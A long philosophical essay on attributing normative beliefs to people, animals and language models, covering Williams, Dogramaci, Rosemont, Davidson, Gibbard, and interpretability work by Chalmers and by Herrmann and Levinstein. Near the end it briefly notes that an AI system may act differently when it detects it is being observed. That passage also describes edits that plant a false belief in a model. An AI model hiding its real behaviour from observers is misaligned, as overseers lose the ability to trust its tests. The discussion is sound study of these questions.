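Schroeter and Schroeter count Williams among several philosophers who hold roughly that a word's normative role fixes its reference, and they think this role is too thin a basis for fixing reference. They imagine a glutton whose life revolves around pizza. The word "pizza" guides his plans, feelings and actions much as "good" guides other people's, but it still means pizza. They ask why the practical role of a moral word should outweigh the way people apply it, when the practical role of the glutton's word does not.

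Schroeter and Schroeter also imagine four people who use a predicate N with the same practical role. Anne applies it only to selfless charity, Beth to wanton cruelty, Chris to satisfying his whims and Doug to eating pizza. Each lives in a separate community where everyone roughly agrees with them. Schroeter and Schroeter argue that what a word refers to should help us explain how people use it, and should set a standard of correctness that has some basis in their own practice. If N referred to maximising happiness, that might help to explain Anne's use of it, but it would be worse than useless for explaining Beth's. It would also be arbitrary to hold Beth to that standard, since nothing in her practice would make it the right one for her. If we had only the practical role to go on, they think it would be better to treat N as merely expressing an attitude.

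The glutton is not much of a problem for Williams. Interpreting the glutton's word "pizza" to mean pizza makes it reasonable for him to apply it whenever he sees flat bread with tomato and cheese on it, while interpreting it to mean "good" would make this unreasonable. The first interpretation leaves him with a silly but not very mysterious passion. Williams claims that a practical role fixes reference only together with the facts about reasons and the rest of the agent's thinking. He uses the same principle for "green", so it is not special to moral words.

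Beth is a harder case. We can explain a good deal of what she does by saying that she thinks cruelty is right, without mentioning happiness. Her practice may also give us some basis for holding her to a standard she has never considered, since she treats N as settling what to do, and some reasons for acting are better than others. But this works only if she would let other considerations count. If she applies N to cruel acts automatically and nothing could change her mind, she is like Suzy, and even Williams would not claim that her word determinately refers to rightness.

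### A moral lottery

Sceptics often argue from the existence of many rival moralities. If a hundred communities all contradict one another, and ours has no special evidence, the chance that we are right seems at most one in a hundred. Sharon Street similarly argues that our ancestors could have evolved to praise infanticide or to value plants above people, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the morality we ended up with were the true one.

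In *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, Dogramaci (2021) replies that these arguments work only if the communities contradict each other, which requires them to use the same moral concepts. If our counterparts who praise infanticide have a different concept, their beliefs may be true without making any of ours false. Whether they contradict us depends on what fixes the content of their thoughts, and Dogramaci argues that neither of two leading kinds of theory about this gives the sceptic what he needs.

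One kind of interpretive charity favours, within limits, the interpretation that makes most of people's beliefs true. An interpreter who follows it will tend to treat each community as mostly right about what it calls "wrong", and so will find little contradiction between communities. Street and Gilbert Harman reason in a similar way, but conclude that moral claims are relative, because whether someone has a reason to do something depends partly on that person's own moral outlook. Street accepts that a perfectly consistent Caligula would have no reason to stop torturing people. Dogramaci thinks we can avoid this conclusion, because a community's outlook may determine which concept its word expresses without being part of what the word is about. Similarly, whether "Snow is white" is true depends on what the words mean in English, but the sentence is about snow, not English. An Aztec who calls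 it permissible to cut out a victim's heart and an Egyptian who calls it impermissible to remove the heart from a body may both be speaking the truth, using different concepts. We can still say, using our own concept, that Caligula has a reason to stop.

This protects the slave-owning cities' beliefs from the sceptic as well as ours. Dogramaci thinks individuals defer to their communities, so a racist congressman cannot make his views true by using "wrong" in his own way. In a slave-owning city, the same deference would count against the first abolitionist. Dogramaci might answer that the citizens' praise for the slave market does not fit with the rest of what they call "fine". If it does fit, the abolitionist says something false when she denies that the sales are fine.

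The other kind of theory, which includes Williams's, favours the interpretation that makes people most rational. Dogramaci points out that what this kind of theory implies depends on what counts as evidence for a moral belief. If our evidence consists of moral intuitions, and different communities have intuitions that involve different concepts, then their beliefs will involve different concepts too. Dogramaci thinks Williams hides this possibility by defining the role of W only by what follows from a W-judgement, which is blame, and not by what would justify the judgement.

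Dogramaci also argues that most people are more like Suzy than Sally. A man who eats a pork chop does not consult a theory that permits eating pigs, and a homophobe who condemns gay sex has seldom reasoned his way to that view. No one described the inhabitants of Moral Twin Earth as having carefully thought through their morality, either. Suzy isn't very strange, since Jeremy Bentham thought that utilitarianism was true by definition. If most people are like her, it is indeterminate whether they contradict us, and the sceptic cannot rely on them.

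But Suzy is unusual because nothing could stop her inference. Dogramaci sets aside Williams's talk of links that nothing could cancel because he thinks no justification is that secure. Williams, however, is describing how Suzy's mind works, not how well justified she is. The man with the pork chop may instantly judge that it is all right to eat, but stop eating pork after reading how intelligent pigs are. If so, his judgement depended on other beliefs, even if he never put them into words. Many people change their moral views in this way, so they are more like Sally than they seem.

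Dogramaci's other objection is that someone like Sally may be impossible. Elizabeth Harman thinks ordinary people are often unjustified in their false moral beliefs, even after thinking honestly about the arguments and listening to people they have good reason to trust. Kieran Setiya thinks the basic evidence for moral beliefs is non-moral facts, such as the fact that an act would harm someone. If he is right, Sally's utilitarianism may go against her total evidence however carefully she reasoned. Dogramaci does not endorse either view, but he is right that Williams gives no argument against Setiya's. Williams's only reply to Harman is that he finds her view more plausible for depraved beliefs than for ordinary mistakes like Sally's.

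Even that concession has an awkward result. If the citizens of a slave-owning city reasoned honestly from misleading evidence to their view of the market, Williams's theory implies that "fine" refers to goodness and that they were wrong. If they had no excuse for their view, they may be like Suzy, and there may be no definite answer to whether what they said about the market was false.

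## Can agents have normative beliefs if they have few normative words, or use them differently?

Williams's Sally has a separate concept of moral wrongness, and she blames people when she applies it. Other communities may give an interpreter less to go on. Imagine four of them:

- The potters have one word, "tob", for anything that is to be done.
- The herders punish and correct one another, but have no word for what anyone ought to do.
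- The weavers blame people for acts they call "vask", but never ask whether an act would be vask when deciding what to do.
- The sailors refuse to do anything they judge "hesh", but never blame anyone who does it.

The herders resemble people and animals that psychologists and philosophers have described. The example of the weavers and sailors builds on a footnote in which Williams supposes that moral wrongness might be tied to blame in one community and to deliberation in another. The potters are invented, although some scholars have thought that classical Chinese had even fewer words of this kind than the potters have.

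### One word for everything that is to be done

The potters use "tob" for mending a cracked kiln, taking the shorter path, visiting the sick and repaying a loan. An interpreter can observe that they argue about what is tob, sometimes admit they were wrong, and usually do what they agree is tob. This is good evidence that they have normative beliefs. "Ought" is a better translation of "tob" than "morally right", because English speakers also use "ought" for everything from chess moves to promises. "Morally right" is too narrow, since there is nothing moral about taking the shorter path.

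To find out whether the potters have specifically moral beliefs, the interpreter has to watch how they treat people who fail to do what is tob. They might laugh at a man who takes the long path but shun a man who doesn't repay a loan, unless he has an excuse. They would then be distinguishing two kinds of failure without having a word for each, and she could report that they think it wrong not to repay a loan. If they treated both men alike, she would have no reason to attribute to them anything more specific than a belief about what ought to be done.

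### Rosemont on classical Chinese

Henry Rosemont's *Against Relativism* (1988) raises a similar issue about a real language. A blog post, All Roads Lead to Jerusalem's *Moral domain not defined by norms* (2011), quotes the main passages. Rosemont says that the classical Chinese of the early Confucians had no word for "moral", "duty", "rights", "choice", "dilemma" or "ought", in the sense of either obligation or prudence. He infers that people whose language has no terms corresponding to "moral" "cannot logically have any moral principles". But he also thinks it absurd to deny that the Confucians had views about human conduct and the good life.

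Rosemont can hold both views because his denial is narrower than it sounds. In a 1991 essay that Rosemont and Ames (2016) reprint in *Confucian Role Ethics*, he argues that nearly all modern Western moral philosophy uses the concept of rights and the idea of a person as a freely choosing individual. He says that early Confucianism should not be called a moral philosophy in the technical sense that covers these theories. But the Confucians could still think that human beings have inherent value. In their introduction, Rosemont and Ames add that roles such as teacher or spouse guide conduct as well as describe people, since one can be a good or a bad teacher. Anyone who believes that someone is a bad teacher has a normative belief, so Rosemont's evidence concerns a particular family of moral concepts and not normative thought in general.

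Rosemont's method is also open to question. The Warp, Weft, and Way blog post *The Lexical Fallacy* quotes a footnote in which he says that we can credit an author with a concept only if the author's text contains a term for it. Bryan Van Norden calls this a fallacy. Aristotle mentioned virtues that had no name in Greek, and most English speakers have the concept of the tip of a shoelace without knowing the word "aglet". Readers of the blog replied that a term may be a phrase, and that Aristotle had phrases for his nameless virtues. One added that Rosemont's principle concerns what we can infer from a text, not which concepts its author had.

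*Translating and Interpreting Chinese Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015; 2019 version) gives an example that supports Rosemont's caution. Someone translating Kant into Sanskrit might use "dharma" for duty. If she also believed that every rational person has some idea of karma, she might attribute that idea to Kant, although it plainly played no part in his thinking. Even the word "dharma" would be misleading, because its meaning is tied to karma.

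Karma differs from shoelace tips, however, because nobody could arrive at the idea of karma without many other beliefs, whereas anyone with shoes can notice the tip of a lace. The concept of rights may be more like karma in this respect. The concept of what ought to be done seems to need much less, perhaps only that people decide what to do and criticise one another's decisions.

Classical Chinese probably also had ways of expressing "ought". In the discussion that follows Manyul's *Prescriptivity, Normativity, "Oughtiness," etc. in Classical Chinese*, one contributor lists *ke* for "permissible", *bu ke* for "impermissible" and *bu ke bu* for "required". The last literally means "not permissible not to". Anyone who can say "may" and "not" can therefore say "must", since a son must mourn his father if and only if he is not permitted not to mourn him. Manyul's own worry, which is harder to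 answer, is that early Chinese writers seem to present a way of doing something by describing how somebody does it, such as how the sage-kings acted. An interpreter may be unable to tell whether a writer is recommending the sage-kings' conduct or only reporting it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry has since changed. It now translates *yi* as "morality" and holds that rival schools shared the concept but disagreed about whether morality was a matter of ritual, benefit or benevolence. If translators instead write "righteousness" and treat it as one item in a list, each school seems to mean something different by the word, and a moral debate looks like a failure to communicate. Hare's missionary would have made the same mistake if he had decided that the cannibals' word simply meant "bold and rich in scalps". Manyul suspects that in parts of the *Mencius* *yi* refers to specific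 conventions about age and kinship. If so, the schools may have shared less than the entry claims. Both sides rely on what the writers recommend and dispute, which is better evidence of the writers' beliefs than the lack of a single word for "ought".

### Correction without a word

The herders can talk about goats and weather and give orders, but they have no word for "ought", "right" or "wrong". When a herder waters his goats out of turn, the others drive the animals back. When a child steps over the food, any adult nearby pulls her away and shows her how to walk round it.

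The lecture notes *Norms-like Patterns* present two views of such behaviour. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought that a rule differs from a habit because people take a critical attitude to breaches. They criticise others and themselves and demand conformity, typically using words like "ought". The psychologist Cecilia Heyes describes "implicit normative behaviours", in which individuals comply with a pattern and enforce it without commenting on it. She argues that reinforcement learning can produce such behaviour without any normative attitudes, so the herders may drive goats back just because this has led to quieter mornings.

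The notes define a norm-like pattern as one that exists because individuals reward, punish or signal compliance, where some of these acts are jointly directed at upholding the pattern. Nobody needs to have this goal in mind, and the background material for the notes includes ants that protect plants in return for food. An interpreter who has seen only compliance and enforcement among the herders can therefore justifiably attribute a norm-like pattern to them, but not yet a belief about what anyone ought to do.

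Andrews (2020), in *Naïve Normativity*, thinks such evidence can support more than this. She starts from Cristina Bicchieri's account, on which people follow a social norm because they believe that others follow it and that others think everyone ought to. This requires beliefs about other people's beliefs, which Andrews considers too demanding even for many human norms. People stand at a customary distance when they talk, and dislike it when a stranger comes too close, without having thought about a rule. A Mapuche man told the anthropologist Joseph Henrich that he put wood ash into his corn dish because "It's our custom". The ash releases niacin, which prevents a fatal disease, but the man did not know this. Elders would still correct a child who left it out.

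Andrews therefore proposes a less demanding kind of norm, which she calls an animal social norm. It requires that members of a community follow a pattern of behavior, that individuals choose to conform to it, and that they expect others to conform and to punish those who don't. The last condition excludes patterns that people follow only for convenience. A left-hander may learn to use his right hand because most notebooks suit right-handed people, but a social norm applies to him only if people also punish him for using his left. Andrews says punishing violations is the only non-verbal evidence we could have that someone thinks others ought to follow a rule.

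Her article presents preliminary evidence that great apes have norms of this kind. *Animal Normativity* (Danón 2019) describes how adult chimpanzees let infants jump on them and steal their food. If an adult attacks an infant, uninvolved females often protest loudly, and other chimpanzees sometimes intervene. Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues argue that the protesters cannot be defending their own interests, so they must have some general expectation about how one ought to behave.

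Danón distinguishes three things that a creature who responds to norms might be able to do:

- She might think about a norm as a norm, and ask whether it is legitimate and whether her conduct and motives conform to it.
- She might have what Danón calls a robust ought-thought, such as that one ought not to hurt infants, without being able to think about the norm itself.
- She might have only what Hannah Ginsborg calls primitive normativity, a sense that what she or another is doing now is appropriate or inappropriate.

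A robust ought-thought requires the ability to represent how things should be separately from how they are. The psychologist Josef Perner thinks children begin to form such separate representations at about two, when they also begin to pretend and to understand that an object may have been moved out of sight. Thomas Suddendorf and Andrew Whiten think great apes can form them too. But an agent could have this ability without using it to think about norms. Danón concludes that primitive normativity would be enough to explain the chimpanzees' protests, but leaves open whether a non-normative explanation would be better.

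The females may simply hate to hear an infant scream, which would explain their protests without any normative belief. Being bystanders rules out some selfish motives, but we can care a great deal about things that do not affect our own interests. So the protests do not show whether a chimpanzee thinks the attack ought to stop or only wants it to stop, and the same is true of the herder who drives back another man's goats.

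### Davidson's high and low standards

Davidson gives conflicting guidance on such cases. In 1978 he wrote that value judgements may express all pro-attitudes. If that means that anyone who wants something thereby judges it good, then wanting something is enough to have a normative belief. The herders would have thousands of such beliefs, and so would the woman who wants only to get wet in the rain, although none of them has any normative words.

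But Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), sets a very high standard for having any belief at all. He says that he will not try to decide whether dolphins, apes, human embryos or politicians are rational, and asks instead what makes anything rational. His answer is having propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and desires. As Ludwig sets it out, his argument that this takes language has three premises:

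1. Any propositional attitude requires a background of beliefs.
2. To have a belief, one must have the concept of belief.
3. To have the concept of belief, one must have language.

Davidson uses surprise to explain the link between belief and the concept of belief. Suppose I think there is a coin in my pocket, reach for it and find nothing. If I am surprised, I come to think that my earlier belief was false. I therefore have the concept of objectivity, which Davidson thinks is a large part of the concept of belief. The two blackberry pickers who disagree about a bush also have this concept, but a creature could sort coins from buttons very reliably without having it.

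In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies questions the second premise. A thinker may need the concept of belief to recognise that she has beliefs, but it is not obvious why she would need it to believe that there is a coin in her pocket. Roskies distinguishes three things Davidson could mean by the concept: the full concept that psychologists test for when they study how children understand other minds, a simpler grasp of objective reality, or an ability to attribute mental states that falls somewhere in between. The simpler the concept, the easier it is to believe that every thinker has it, but the harder it is to see why it would require language.

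Ludwig finds that the argument depends mostly on its third premise. That premise needs some reason to think that only conversation could give the concept of error a use, and Davidson admits that he has no proof of this. Ludwig's walker, who mistook a withered tree for a man, found a use for the concept by herself. He adds that a thinker could also compare her view with that of a creature with whom she shares no language. If one animal could see that another was looking for food in the wrong place, it would have a use for the idea of a mistake before either could speak.

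The 1978 remark and the 1982 argument are consistent, and together they imply that the herders have normative beliefs because they can speak and want things, while the chimpanzees do not even want the attack to stop. But the reasoning behind "Rational Animals" is hard to reconcile with this undemanding view of normative belief. If believing that there is a coin in your pocket requires the idea that you might be wrong about it, then presumably so does believing that getting wet is good. The rain-lover can be wrong about where it will rain, but nothing in her story suggests that she could think herself wrong to want rain.

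### Normative belief or strong desire?

An interpreter could look for four kinds of evidence about whether a herder believes that people *ought* to wait their turn or just strongly wants them to.

Regret can be evidence of a normative belief. Suppose a herder waters his goats out of turn and is miserable afterwards. If he is miserable because his friends now avoid him, a desire for company explains it. His misery is better evidence that he thinks he did wrong if nobody noticed and the goats are thriving. Danón reports Ginsborg's example of a child who has learned to sort blocks by colour and gets upset when she finds a red one that she left among the blue. The block has done no harm, so she seems to be upset that it is in the wrong place. But she may just want each pile to be a single colour. To regret a past action in the fuller sense, she must think that she ought to have done something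 else. According to Danón, a creature with only primitive normativity may be unable to do this, because its sense of what is appropriate covers only what is happening now.

**Acting against one's own judgement.** An interpreter who attributes only desires to the herder has to say that he jumped the queue because he most wanted to. If he later wishes he had waited, she has to say that his desires have changed. To say that he acted against his judgement, she has to attribute to him something other than a desire, which conflicted with his strongest desire at the time.

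Allan Gibbard gives an example of this in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990). In Stanley Milgram's experiments, volunteers obeyed an experimenter who told them to give another person what they believed were painful electric shocks. Many were very distressed but carried on. Gibbard thinks they accepted a norm against hurting the man but were in the grip of another norm, to be cooperative. Their protests make this plausible. It would be much harder to recognise the same conflict in a herder who cannot say "I shouldn't be doing this". If he watered his goats at night, that would show only that he expected the others to punish him.

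Accepting correction can be evidence of a normative belief, but a herder who waits his turn after a beating may have learned only to avoid blows, as animals do. The evidence is better if he also waits when he is alone, and stops others from jumping the queue when he has nothing to gain. The best evidence would be that he treats his earlier view as mistaken, as Davidson does when he believes there is a coin in his pocket and then finds the pocket empty. A woman who comes to prefer dry wine to sweet does not usually think her old taste was an error, but one who used to think it fine to read her sister's letters, and no longer does, thinks she was wrong.

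**Asking for reasons.** Christine Korsgaard thinks humans differ from other animals because we can step back from an impulse and ask whether we have good reason to follow it. A herder who asked why he should wait, and was not satisfied with "because we will hit you" or "because I want you to", would be looking for something other than facts about force and desire. This would be strong evidence of a normative belief. But not everyone with normative beliefs asks such questions. The Mapuche man could say only that adding ash was the custom, and he may well have thought that a cook who left it out had made the dish wrongly.

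A philosopher with a Humean view of desire could explain each of these cases by adding another desire. The troubled herder might want to be the sort of man who waits his turn, and the woman who read her sister's letters might now wish she had not wanted to read them. But if the philosopher adds enough desires about desires, and says that people can be mistaken about which ones to have, it becomes unclear how his account differs from one on which these people have normative beliefs. Explaining the rain-lover doesn't require these additions, because she shows no sign of treating her love of rain as something that could be mistaken. Whether the herders have normative beliefs remains open. Most of the evidence that would settle this is easier to observe in people who can talk about what they have done, but people can do that without a special word for "ought".

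### Plans for what to do

In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), Gibbard treats a judgement about what one ought to do as a state of planning, which offers an alternative to searching for a special kind of belief. To conclude that packing is "the thing to do" is to decide to pack. We can also plan for situations we will never be in. Someone who asks what to do if she is Caesar at the Rubicon, and decides against crossing, thinks that Caesar ought not to have crossed. Another person who decides to cross disagrees with her, even if they agree about every historical fact.

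Plans can also combine with ordinary beliefs in logical reasoning. Gibbard represents what a person thinks as a set of pairs, each consisting of a way the world might be and a complete plan for what to do. In a simplified case, it is either raining or dry, and a woman can either bring in the washing or leave it out, which gives four pairs. If she accepts "either it is dry or bringing in the washing is the thing to do", she rules out only the pair in which it is raining and she plans to leave the washing out. When she hears the rain start, she also rules out the two dry pairs, leaving only the pair in which it is raining and she plans to bring the washing in. "Or" has the same meaning throughout, although half of the sentence expresses a plan. This partly answers Davidson's complaint that philosophers who deny that moral judgements are true or false cannot explain the logical words in them.

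The potters' word "tob" fits this account very well because it means almost exactly what Gibbard means by "the thing to do". The account also distinguishes planning from wanting. A man can want to stay in bed and want to catch the early boat without being confused, but he can't coherently plan to do both. But the rain-lover makes plans too. She intends to walk west if clouds gather there, and east if the wind turns. On Gibbard's view, she seems to think that walking west is the thing to do, so his standard for normative judgement may be nearly as low as Davidson's in 1978. Perhaps we should accept that she has judgements about what to do, but none about what is worth wanting or what anyone deserves blame for. Gibbard would look for judgements about blame in how people plan to feel. As Williams notes, Gibbard argued in his 1990 book that an act is wrong if and only if it is rational for the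 person who did it to feel guilty and for others to be angry with him.

### Blame without deliberation, and deliberation without blame

The weavers meet at the end of each season to discuss what everyone has done. They call some acts vask, such as hiding a dead neighbour's cloth from his children, and they blame the people who did them unless they had an excuse. But when a weaver is deciding whether to hide the cloth, neither she nor anyone advising her asks whether it would be vask. An interpreter can see that the weavers use the word when they blame people but not when they decide what to do.

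"Vask" meets Williams's definition of the blame role, which doesn't mention deliberation, so by his stability thesis it should refer to wrongness. But he limits the thesis to concepts for which conceptual-role determinism holds. It failed for Suzy and may fail here too. It is reasonable to blame people for acting wrongly, but not to judge that an act would be wrong and give this no weight in deciding whether to do it. Perhaps "vask" means something like "bound to anger people", although prudent people would also give that some weight when deciding what to do.

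The interpreter could learn more by watching how the weavers react to their own vask acts. If a weaver feels guilty about hers, and not merely afraid of the meeting, the interpreter can reasonably say that she believes she acted wrongly and that this belief strangely fails to guide her. If she blames only other people for their vask acts, the interpreter has less reason to say so.

The sailors ask of every plan whether it would be hesh, and drop it if they decide that it would. When a man does something hesh, they show him where he went wrong, as they would if he had misread a chart, and they are not angry with him. Since they correct one another and ask for reasons, they clearly have beliefs about what ought not to be done. Whether these are *moral* beliefs depends on whether morality requires blame. John Skorupski defines wrongness in terms of blame, so on his view nothing the sailors do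 shows that they have the concept of wrongness. Ralph Wedgwood's first suggestion is that to judge an act wrong is to be led to judge that not doing it would be better, all things considered. On that view, the sailors may well have that concept.

Williams suggests that we might not need to choose. A concept could refer to wrongness by playing either role, as long as the right normative premises hold for each. If reasonable people blame others only for acting wrongly, the weavers' word should refer to wrongness. If reasonable people also rule out acts in the sailors' way only because those acts are wrong, the sailors' word should refer to the same property. The two peoples could then disagree about whether it is wrong to hide the cloth, even though the weavers never consult their judgement before acting and the sailors never blame anyone afterwards. Skorupski gives some reason to expect this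 convergence. He argues that the importance of wrongness in deliberation follows from its connection with blame.

But the premise about the sailors looks false. A reasonable person also rules out acts that are merely foolish. If she judges that, all things considered, she ought not to do something, this leads her directly to prefer not doing it, even when it would not be wrong. So "hesh" could refer either to what is wrong or to whatever one ought not to do. Blame raises a similar problem, since people talk of blaming themselves for choices that were unwise but harmed nobody else. Williams has to call this loose speech, and he admits that otherwise he would need a narrower account of the feeling. In the sailors' case, at least, the interpreter can find out more by asking them whether it would be hesh for a man alone on a raft, whom nobody will miss, to eat a fish that he knows will make him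 ill.

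## Can beliefs and desires be attributed to artificial agents by the same method?

An interpreter who asks the sailors about the man on the raft already knows that they mean something by their answers, but she can't assume this about a computer program. Alan Turing proposed that if a machine's typed answers are indistinguishable from a person's, we should say that it can think. In his essay "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson objected that a machine thinks only if it means something by its answers, and that the answers alone cannot show that it does. If the machine types "It is raining", the questioner can tell that this is a proper English sentence. But unlike the interpreter who heard "Es regnet", she can't see whether rain had anything to do with it.

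Davidson objected that Turing's test leaves out too much of what is outside the machine, whereas a more common complaint is that it considers only the machine's outward behaviour. He thought the questioner would need to observe the machine together with the things around it. He also thought that a machine's words could mean something only if it had a history of dealing with objects and with other speakers.

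### Triangulating with a machine

To triangulate with someone, a machine would have to respond both to that person and to the things around them. Suppose a robot with a camera picks blackberries alongside a woman. When she calls out, it comes to look at her bush, and when it stops picking, she checks whether its bush is empty. One day they find a bush with no berries, and the woman says it is their usual bush, while the robot says they took a wrong turn. The robot then recognises the gate behind the bush, withdraws its claim and corrects its map. An interpreter watching them would have much the same evidence as if both pickers were human. Davidson might still ask whether the robot understands that it was mistaken or has merely replaced one map with another.

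A chatbot that receives only text is in a worse position to triangulate with its user, because they can't both perceive a physical object such as a bush. They may still be able to respond to the same thing, such as a faulty line of code that both are trying to repair. So a machine may be able to triangulate with us about some things and not others.

Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, argues that a machine without causal connections would lack some concepts but could still think. He imagines Robo-John, who talks exactly like an ordinary man, John, but came together by chance in a sandstorm. Kuczynski accepts that Robo-John cannot mean Plato by "Plato", because nothing connects him to Plato. But someone who dreams of a pink elephant is thinking, he argues, even though there is no elephant. A brain in a vat could also understand what a leg is, since that only requires knowing what legs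 do, and it could be as good at mathematics as anyone. Kuczynski leaves open whether Turing's machine thinks.

The point about mathematics is persuasive. But Davidson would ask what makes any brain state a thought about legs, and Kuczynski's main reason for saying that the brain has such thoughts is that it seems obvious.

Unlike a chatbot formed by chance in a sandstorm, real chatbots run on language models, programs that learn to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. People who had seen water and legs wrote much of that text, and most people alive today are also connected to Plato only through texts. Herrmann and Levinstein note in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) that Mandelkern and Linzen appeal to external connections to argue that language models can refer to things. Even if this argument works, Davidson could reply that a reader of Plato has also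 learned many other words through contact with people and things, whereas a model trained only on text has not.

### Chalmers's thought log

An interpreter of machines can examine their internal workings, which gives her a large advantage over Davidson's interpreter. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to work out a system's propositional attitudes from the computational facts about it and any relevant facts about its surroundings. For an artificial neural network, the computational facts include its structure, inputs and outputs, history, weights (the strengths of its internal connections) and activations (its activity at each moment).

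Chalmers calls this project propositional interpretability. Researchers can already find activity that seems to correspond to particular concepts, but he thinks this is not enough. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers would also need to know the system's attitude toward the proposition, since believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

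The long-term aim is what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running record of a system's attitudes. A chess program's log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or Plato was a baker, and so on for any other claim put after "or". Chalmers suggests recording only active attitudes, or the most important ones.

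Chalmers's approach is closer to Lewis's project than to Davidson's. He takes account of what goes on inside a system, as Lewis did with Karl, whereas he describes Davidson's interpreter as restricted to behaviour. He also finds a possible format for log entries in Lewis's paper. Lewis did not think anyone could really collect the data about Karl, but engineers can read every weight in a neural network and rerun it with one weight changed.

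Lewis also stated principles for getting from the physical facts to the attitudes, including charity. Chalmers hopes to do this with a theory of content, and admits that nobody has a complete one. He expects such a theory to use two kinds of principle. According to information principles, a state represents cats if it tends to occur when cats are around. According to use principles, it represents cats if it leads to behaviour directed at cats.

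A study by Meng and colleagues, which Chalmers discusses, illustrates the second kind of principle. They found the activity that mattered most when a language model completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and altered the model so that it answered "Rome". The altered model also advised people to fly to Rome if they wanted to see the tower, so the change seemed to affect more than one phrase. A person who believed the tower was in Rome would probably also complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", but the model did not. Its state had some of the connections that Davidson expects of a belief, but lacked an obvious one.

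Chalmers allows the entries in a log to be "generalized" attitudes, which need not be beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Even a thermostat could have them if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This lets researchers talk about a system's goals without first settling whether it has a mind. But it also means a successful log would not answer Davidson, since the thermostat has no idea that it could be wrong about the temperature.

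### Four conditions on a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein set a higher standard for language models. They too look inside the system, partly because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on it. An economist can pay people for accurate forecasts, but a language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it.

Some sceptics think the search is hopeless because a language model only predicts words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped. A model might likewise track which sentences are true because that helps it predict text.

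To find out, researchers use probes. A probe is a separate program that receives a model's internal activity while the model processes a sentence, but not the sentence itself. Researchers train the probe on labelled examples and then test whether it can tell true sentences from false ones. Herrmann and Levinstein think that a state found in this way is like a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions:

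- **Accuracy:** on questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the state mostly marks true sentences as true and false ones as false.
- **Coherence:** these marks are consistent. A sentence and its negation get opposite marks, rewording makes no difference, and the state also covers combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** the state works in the same way for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
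- **Use:** the model relies on the state, in the way one relies on a belief, when it works out what to say.

Herrmann and Levinstein's first two criteria, accuracy and coherence, resemble the two halves of Davidson's principle of charity. Their third, uniformity, requires a model to represent its beliefs in the same way across subjects. Davidson and Lewis did not require this of people. Herrmann and Levinstein defend it on practical grounds, since a probe that works only on statements about cities cannot show what a model believes about job applicants.

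A state can do well on accuracy and badly on coherence. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that classified sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, which is about chance. The probes had therefore not found a general mark of truth.

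Coherence is not enough either, because a state could coherently track what is true in some imaginary world, and it would not then be a belief about our world. Even a probe whose results are both accurate and coherent may be detecting whether a sentence is both true and easy to check online, rather than simply whether it is true. Researchers can test the probe only on settled questions, where nearly everything true is also easy to check, so their tests would rarely distinguish the two.

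This is one reason to require that a model use an internal state before we count that state as a belief. Marks and Tegmark altered the activity that seemed to mark a statement as true, so that it resembled the activity for false statements, and observed whether the model became worse at classifying the statement. If the model systematically gets worse, it was probably relying on that activity. They also found that the activity marking truth could differ between closely related kinds of statement, such as affirmative and negative sentences about cities, which is evidence against the model representing truth uniformly.

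Later work is more encouraging. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, report that Marks and Tegmark found a clear structure for truth in sufficiently large models. Bürger and colleagues found two patterns, one that carries over to new topics and one that depends on whether a sentence is affirmative or negative. This may help explain why probes trained only on affirmative sentences failed. Friedman and Duede still see no consensus that such models have beliefs.

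The accuracy condition also departs from Lewis, who asked what Karl ought to believe given his evidence. Suppose engineers trained a model entirely on the newspapers of a country that invents its harvest figures. Lewis would expect the model to have false beliefs about the harvests, and Williams would call those beliefs reasonable. Herrmann and Levinstein see the appeal of requiring reasonableness instead, but they choose accuracy because it is much easier to test and better explains a model's success. They allow that reasonableness might be better for models trained on unusual data. Their condition is therefore a good way to start looking for beliefs, though it is a poor account of what having a belief is.

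### Believing something or just going along with it

A lawyer may treat her client as innocent throughout a trial without believing that he is. Philosophers call this acceptance. It guides what she says in court, and she tries to keep it consistent with everything else she says there. But she would not rely on it when deciding whether to lend him money. Beliefs depend on evidence and stay much the same across situations, while acceptance changes with what is at stake.

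Friedman and Duede argue that current probes cannot distinguish what a model believes from what it merely accepts for the sake of a conversation. A state that records only acceptance could also be accurate and fairly coherent, occur across many subjects and influence the model's answers. To find out whether the model believes that a certain mushroom is edible, researchers would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes separately. They might compare what it says in a quiz, in a story and in reply to someone about to cook the mushroom. Friedman and Duede treat a language model's environment as a conversation in a broad sense, which researchers can vary by changing the model's training, the user's requests, the model's tools and how much of the earlier exchange it can see.

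Friedman and Duede support this with an example from biology. When researchers studying weakly electric fish applied electrical signals to the whole fish, they missed part of what its nervous system could do. After watching the fish catch prey, they realised that prey produces narrower signals. When they applied those, they discovered a filtering mechanism. Friedman and Duede expect behaviour to suggest what to look for inside language models too.

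Friedman and Duede give a similar warning about intentions. While writing a couplet, one model settled on "hat" as its final word, but "cat" continued to influence how it wrote the line. They argue that this internal evidence alone does not show that the model lacked a commitment to "hat", because people also make plans while leaving a Plan B open.

Herrmann and Levinstein could accept nearly all of this. A researcher could measure a model's internal state while varying the stakes, although Friedman and Duede are right that nobody has yet worked out what data such a test would need. Behaviour can also mislead because, as they acknowledge, a system may act differently when it detects that someone is observing it. A lawyer who knew that someone was testing her sincerity could offer to lend her client the money, and an interpreter who could see inside her head would then have an advantage.

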